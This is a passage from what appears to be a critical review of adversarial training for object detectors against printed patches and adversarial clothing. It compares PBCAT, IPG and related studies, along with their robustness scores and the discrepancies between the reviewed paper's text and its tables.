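The results also depend heavily on the settings. Keeping 30% of the sub-patches instead of 50% lowers the AdvPatch score from 77.6 to 51.3, and keeping 70% lowers it to 63.0. Treating every pixel as its own sub-patch gives a score of 67.4 under AdvPatch and 20.4 under AdvTexture, but 59.4 under AdvCaT, which is slightly better than the standard setting.

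Li and colleagues compared these settings on the same attacks they used for the final result and reported no repeated runs, so the published figures are probably somewhat too high. The AdvPatch result seems more reliable than the others, because two versions with only 16 sub-patches scored 78.3 and 80.4. Those versions scored about 50 under AdvTexture, and 46.2 and 38.5 under AdvCaT, so the best setting for patches is not the best one for clothing.

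### Why did patches alone not help?

The detector trained only on patches scored 35.4 under AdvPatch, two points below the detector without adversarial training. A difference this small may be due to chance, but the lack of any benefit needs an explanation, since patch training gave classifiers their best protection against patches.

The limit of 64/255 is an obvious possible cause of the poor result. A training patch could change a pixel by only a quarter of its range, while a printed patch can have any colour the printer can produce. Wu and colleagues set no such limit. The face recognizer in *Embodied Active Defense*, which also seems to have been trained on weak patches, did badly too.

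But the limit can't be the only reason. The version with solid patches and global noise had the same limit and scored 72.8, 17 points more than AdvOD did with noise alone. Training on bounded patches evidently helped that detector against full-strength ones.

Perhaps a detector trained only on patches learns to recognize them by their appearance. All its training patches are squares of moderate contrast with sharp edges, on an otherwise clean picture. It could learn to discount such squares without becoming less sensitive to anything else, which might not help against AdvPatch because it looks quite different. Adding global noise during training would make this shortcut less useful, because adversarial patterns would then appear all over the picture. It would also make the detector's features more stable in general, which might extend its resistance from moderate patches to strong ones. Li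 and colleagues tested neither idea.

A simple experiment would be to raise the limit to 255 and train without noise. The formula in *PBCAT* allows this, but the experiments vary only the size of the patch. With 16 sub-patches, enlarging the square's side from 28% to 57% of the box's diagonal lowered the AdvPatch score from 78.3 to 63.4. Li and colleagues guess that large strong patches destroy too much of the object for the detector to learn from. That is plausible for a square this large, but it gives little reason to expect the same problem with small patches at full strength, since training classifiers on such patches worked well.

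### Checking the claims

Some statements in *PBCAT* do not match its tables. Li and colleagues write that L∞ training outperformed all the defences that do not use adversarial training, but two of those defences scored higher than AdvOD's 56.1 under AdvPatch. Jedi, which finds and removes areas of high entropy (roughly, visual disorder), scored 64.4, and SAC, which locates and masks the patch, scored 57.1. Li and colleagues also call SAC the best of these defences, although Jedi scored higher.

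For clothing, the claim holds for AdvOD. No defence without adversarial training scored above 6.0 against either clothing pattern. One such defence, the feature clipping of Yu and colleagues, raised the AdvPatch score from 37.3 to 53.0 but reached only 6.0 and 5.8 against clothing. Clipping is weaker against less concentrated attacks, and clothing is an extreme case of these.

Two other discrepancies are minor. The score against AdvTexture is 60.2 in the main comparison but 63.3 in the tests of the method's parts. The text gives PBCAT's lead over AdvOD under PGDPatch as 6.1 points, but the figures in the table differ by 7.1.

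The choice of baseline matters more. Li and colleagues emphasize that PBCAT beat L∞ training by 28.1 points on FCOS under AdvPatch. Most of that lead comes from L∞ training lowering FCOS's score. PBCAT beat the standard FCOS, which scored 53.9, by only 4.1 points.

*PBCAT* also reports no L∞ test of its models. Adding patches may have weakened the protection against faint changes, as it did in the video classifiers. Li, Chen and Hu had already built the necessary attacks, and AdvOD's score of 25.5 under one of them could have served as a comparison. *PBCAT* shows that including faint changes in training can help against patches and clothing, but without an L∞ test it does not show that one detector can resist both patches and faint changes.

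The remaining tests in *PBCAT* are easier for the defence. The PBCAT version scored 90.9 and 86.3 on the Inria pictures against patches that two other methods had optimized on the standard Faster R-CNN. Because those patches were not optimized against the PBCAT version itself, its 77.6 under AdvPatch is the better guide to its robustness. Li and colleagues also ran the detector on four videos of people wearing real AdvTexture and AdvCaT clothes. It found the wearers in most frames, where the standard detector often missed them, but Li and colleagues give no counts. The makers of the two attacks supplied the videos, so the clothes had presumably not been optimized against PBCAT either.

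### Tests by other groups

The largest recent comparison of patch defences for detectors does not include adversarial training. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, tested 11 defences on 11 detectors with 94 types of patch. Nine look for patches or remove them, and the other two are provably robust under strict assumptions about the patch.

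Their results still help interpret those in *PBCAT*, because both studies include NAPGuard, a defence that detects patches with a separate network. Zheng and colleagues made their patches on the undefended detectors, and NAPGuard raised the average AP50 of Faster R-CNN from 46.4 to 85.8. In *PBCAT*, where the attacker also knew about the defence, NAPGuard raised the score only from 37.3 to 47.0. The two studies used different patches and pictures, but Zheng and colleagues also report that attacks designed around a defence can get past most existing defences. L∞ training would therefore compare much less favourably with these defences if the attacker did not know about them.

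Two other groups trained detectors on patches, using the fast YOLO family. Li and colleagues had left YOLO out because no adversarially pretrained backbones were available for it. They write that a detector needs such a backbone for adversarial training to succeed, although their own MTD result against AdvPatch suggests that this is not always true.

Lee, Na and colleagues (2025), in *IPG*, developed a faster way to make many different patches. Their method produced 25 patches in about 113 hours, while the usual method took 49 hours to make one. They pasted 50 such patches into training pictures for a YOLOv5 detector and included an equal number of clean pictures. AP50 on clean pictures fell only slightly, from 65.8 to 65.5.

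On the patches used in training, the share of objects that the detector missed fell from 62.1% to 16.2%. When Lee and colleagues optimized new patches against the retrained detector, it missed 58.8%. The training therefore gave very little protection against an attacker who could make new patches. The 16.2% may also be too favourable. In that test, the detector's average precision over several overlap thresholds was 75.5, compared with only 46.8 on clean pictures, so the two figures almost certainly come from different pictures.

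Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, repeated this cycle for five rounds on YOLOv10. In each round, they made patches that hide people from the current detector, then retrained it on them. In training, each person had a 25% chance of carrying a patch. Bayer and colleagues warn that if the chance is too high, the detector may learn to treat the patch as part of a person.

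They also measured the effect of covering part of the picture alone by replacing the patches with plain grey squares. The standard detector's average precision, again over several overlap thresholds, was 59 on clean pictures and 52 with grey squares. When each round added one patch and training used only the latest, optimized patches took away another 10 points on average and up to 16.

Detectors that trained on three new patches per round resisted the latest patches better but lost some resistance to the previous round's patches. Keeping all earlier patches in the training set solved this problem. Later detectors were then more robust on average, with almost no loss on clean pictures, but new patches still worked against them. Retraining helped more than in Lee and colleagues' single round, but it never fully restored the scores to their level with grey squares.

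Neither group tested L∞ attacks. Both kept the patches fixed while the detector learned, so neither used adversarial training in the strict sense. PBCAT recomputes its patches during training but limits their strength. None of the three studies trained a detector on full-strength patches recomputed throughout training, as Wu and colleagues did with classifiers. The three studies' weak results with patches alone therefore do not show that such training would fail.

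Li and colleagues consider the method of Wu and colleagues too computationally demanding. By their count, it needs n × (t + k) runs of the network for each update, where n is the number of objects, t the number of positions tried and k the number of PGD steps. For 10 objects, 100 positions and 50 steps, that makes 1,500 runs, compared with one for PBCAT. This count is too high, because a single PGD step can update the patches on all objects at once, as the PGDPatch attack does. The total would then be 1,050 runs, 1,000 of them for finding positions, and choosing positions at random or by gradient would remove most of those.
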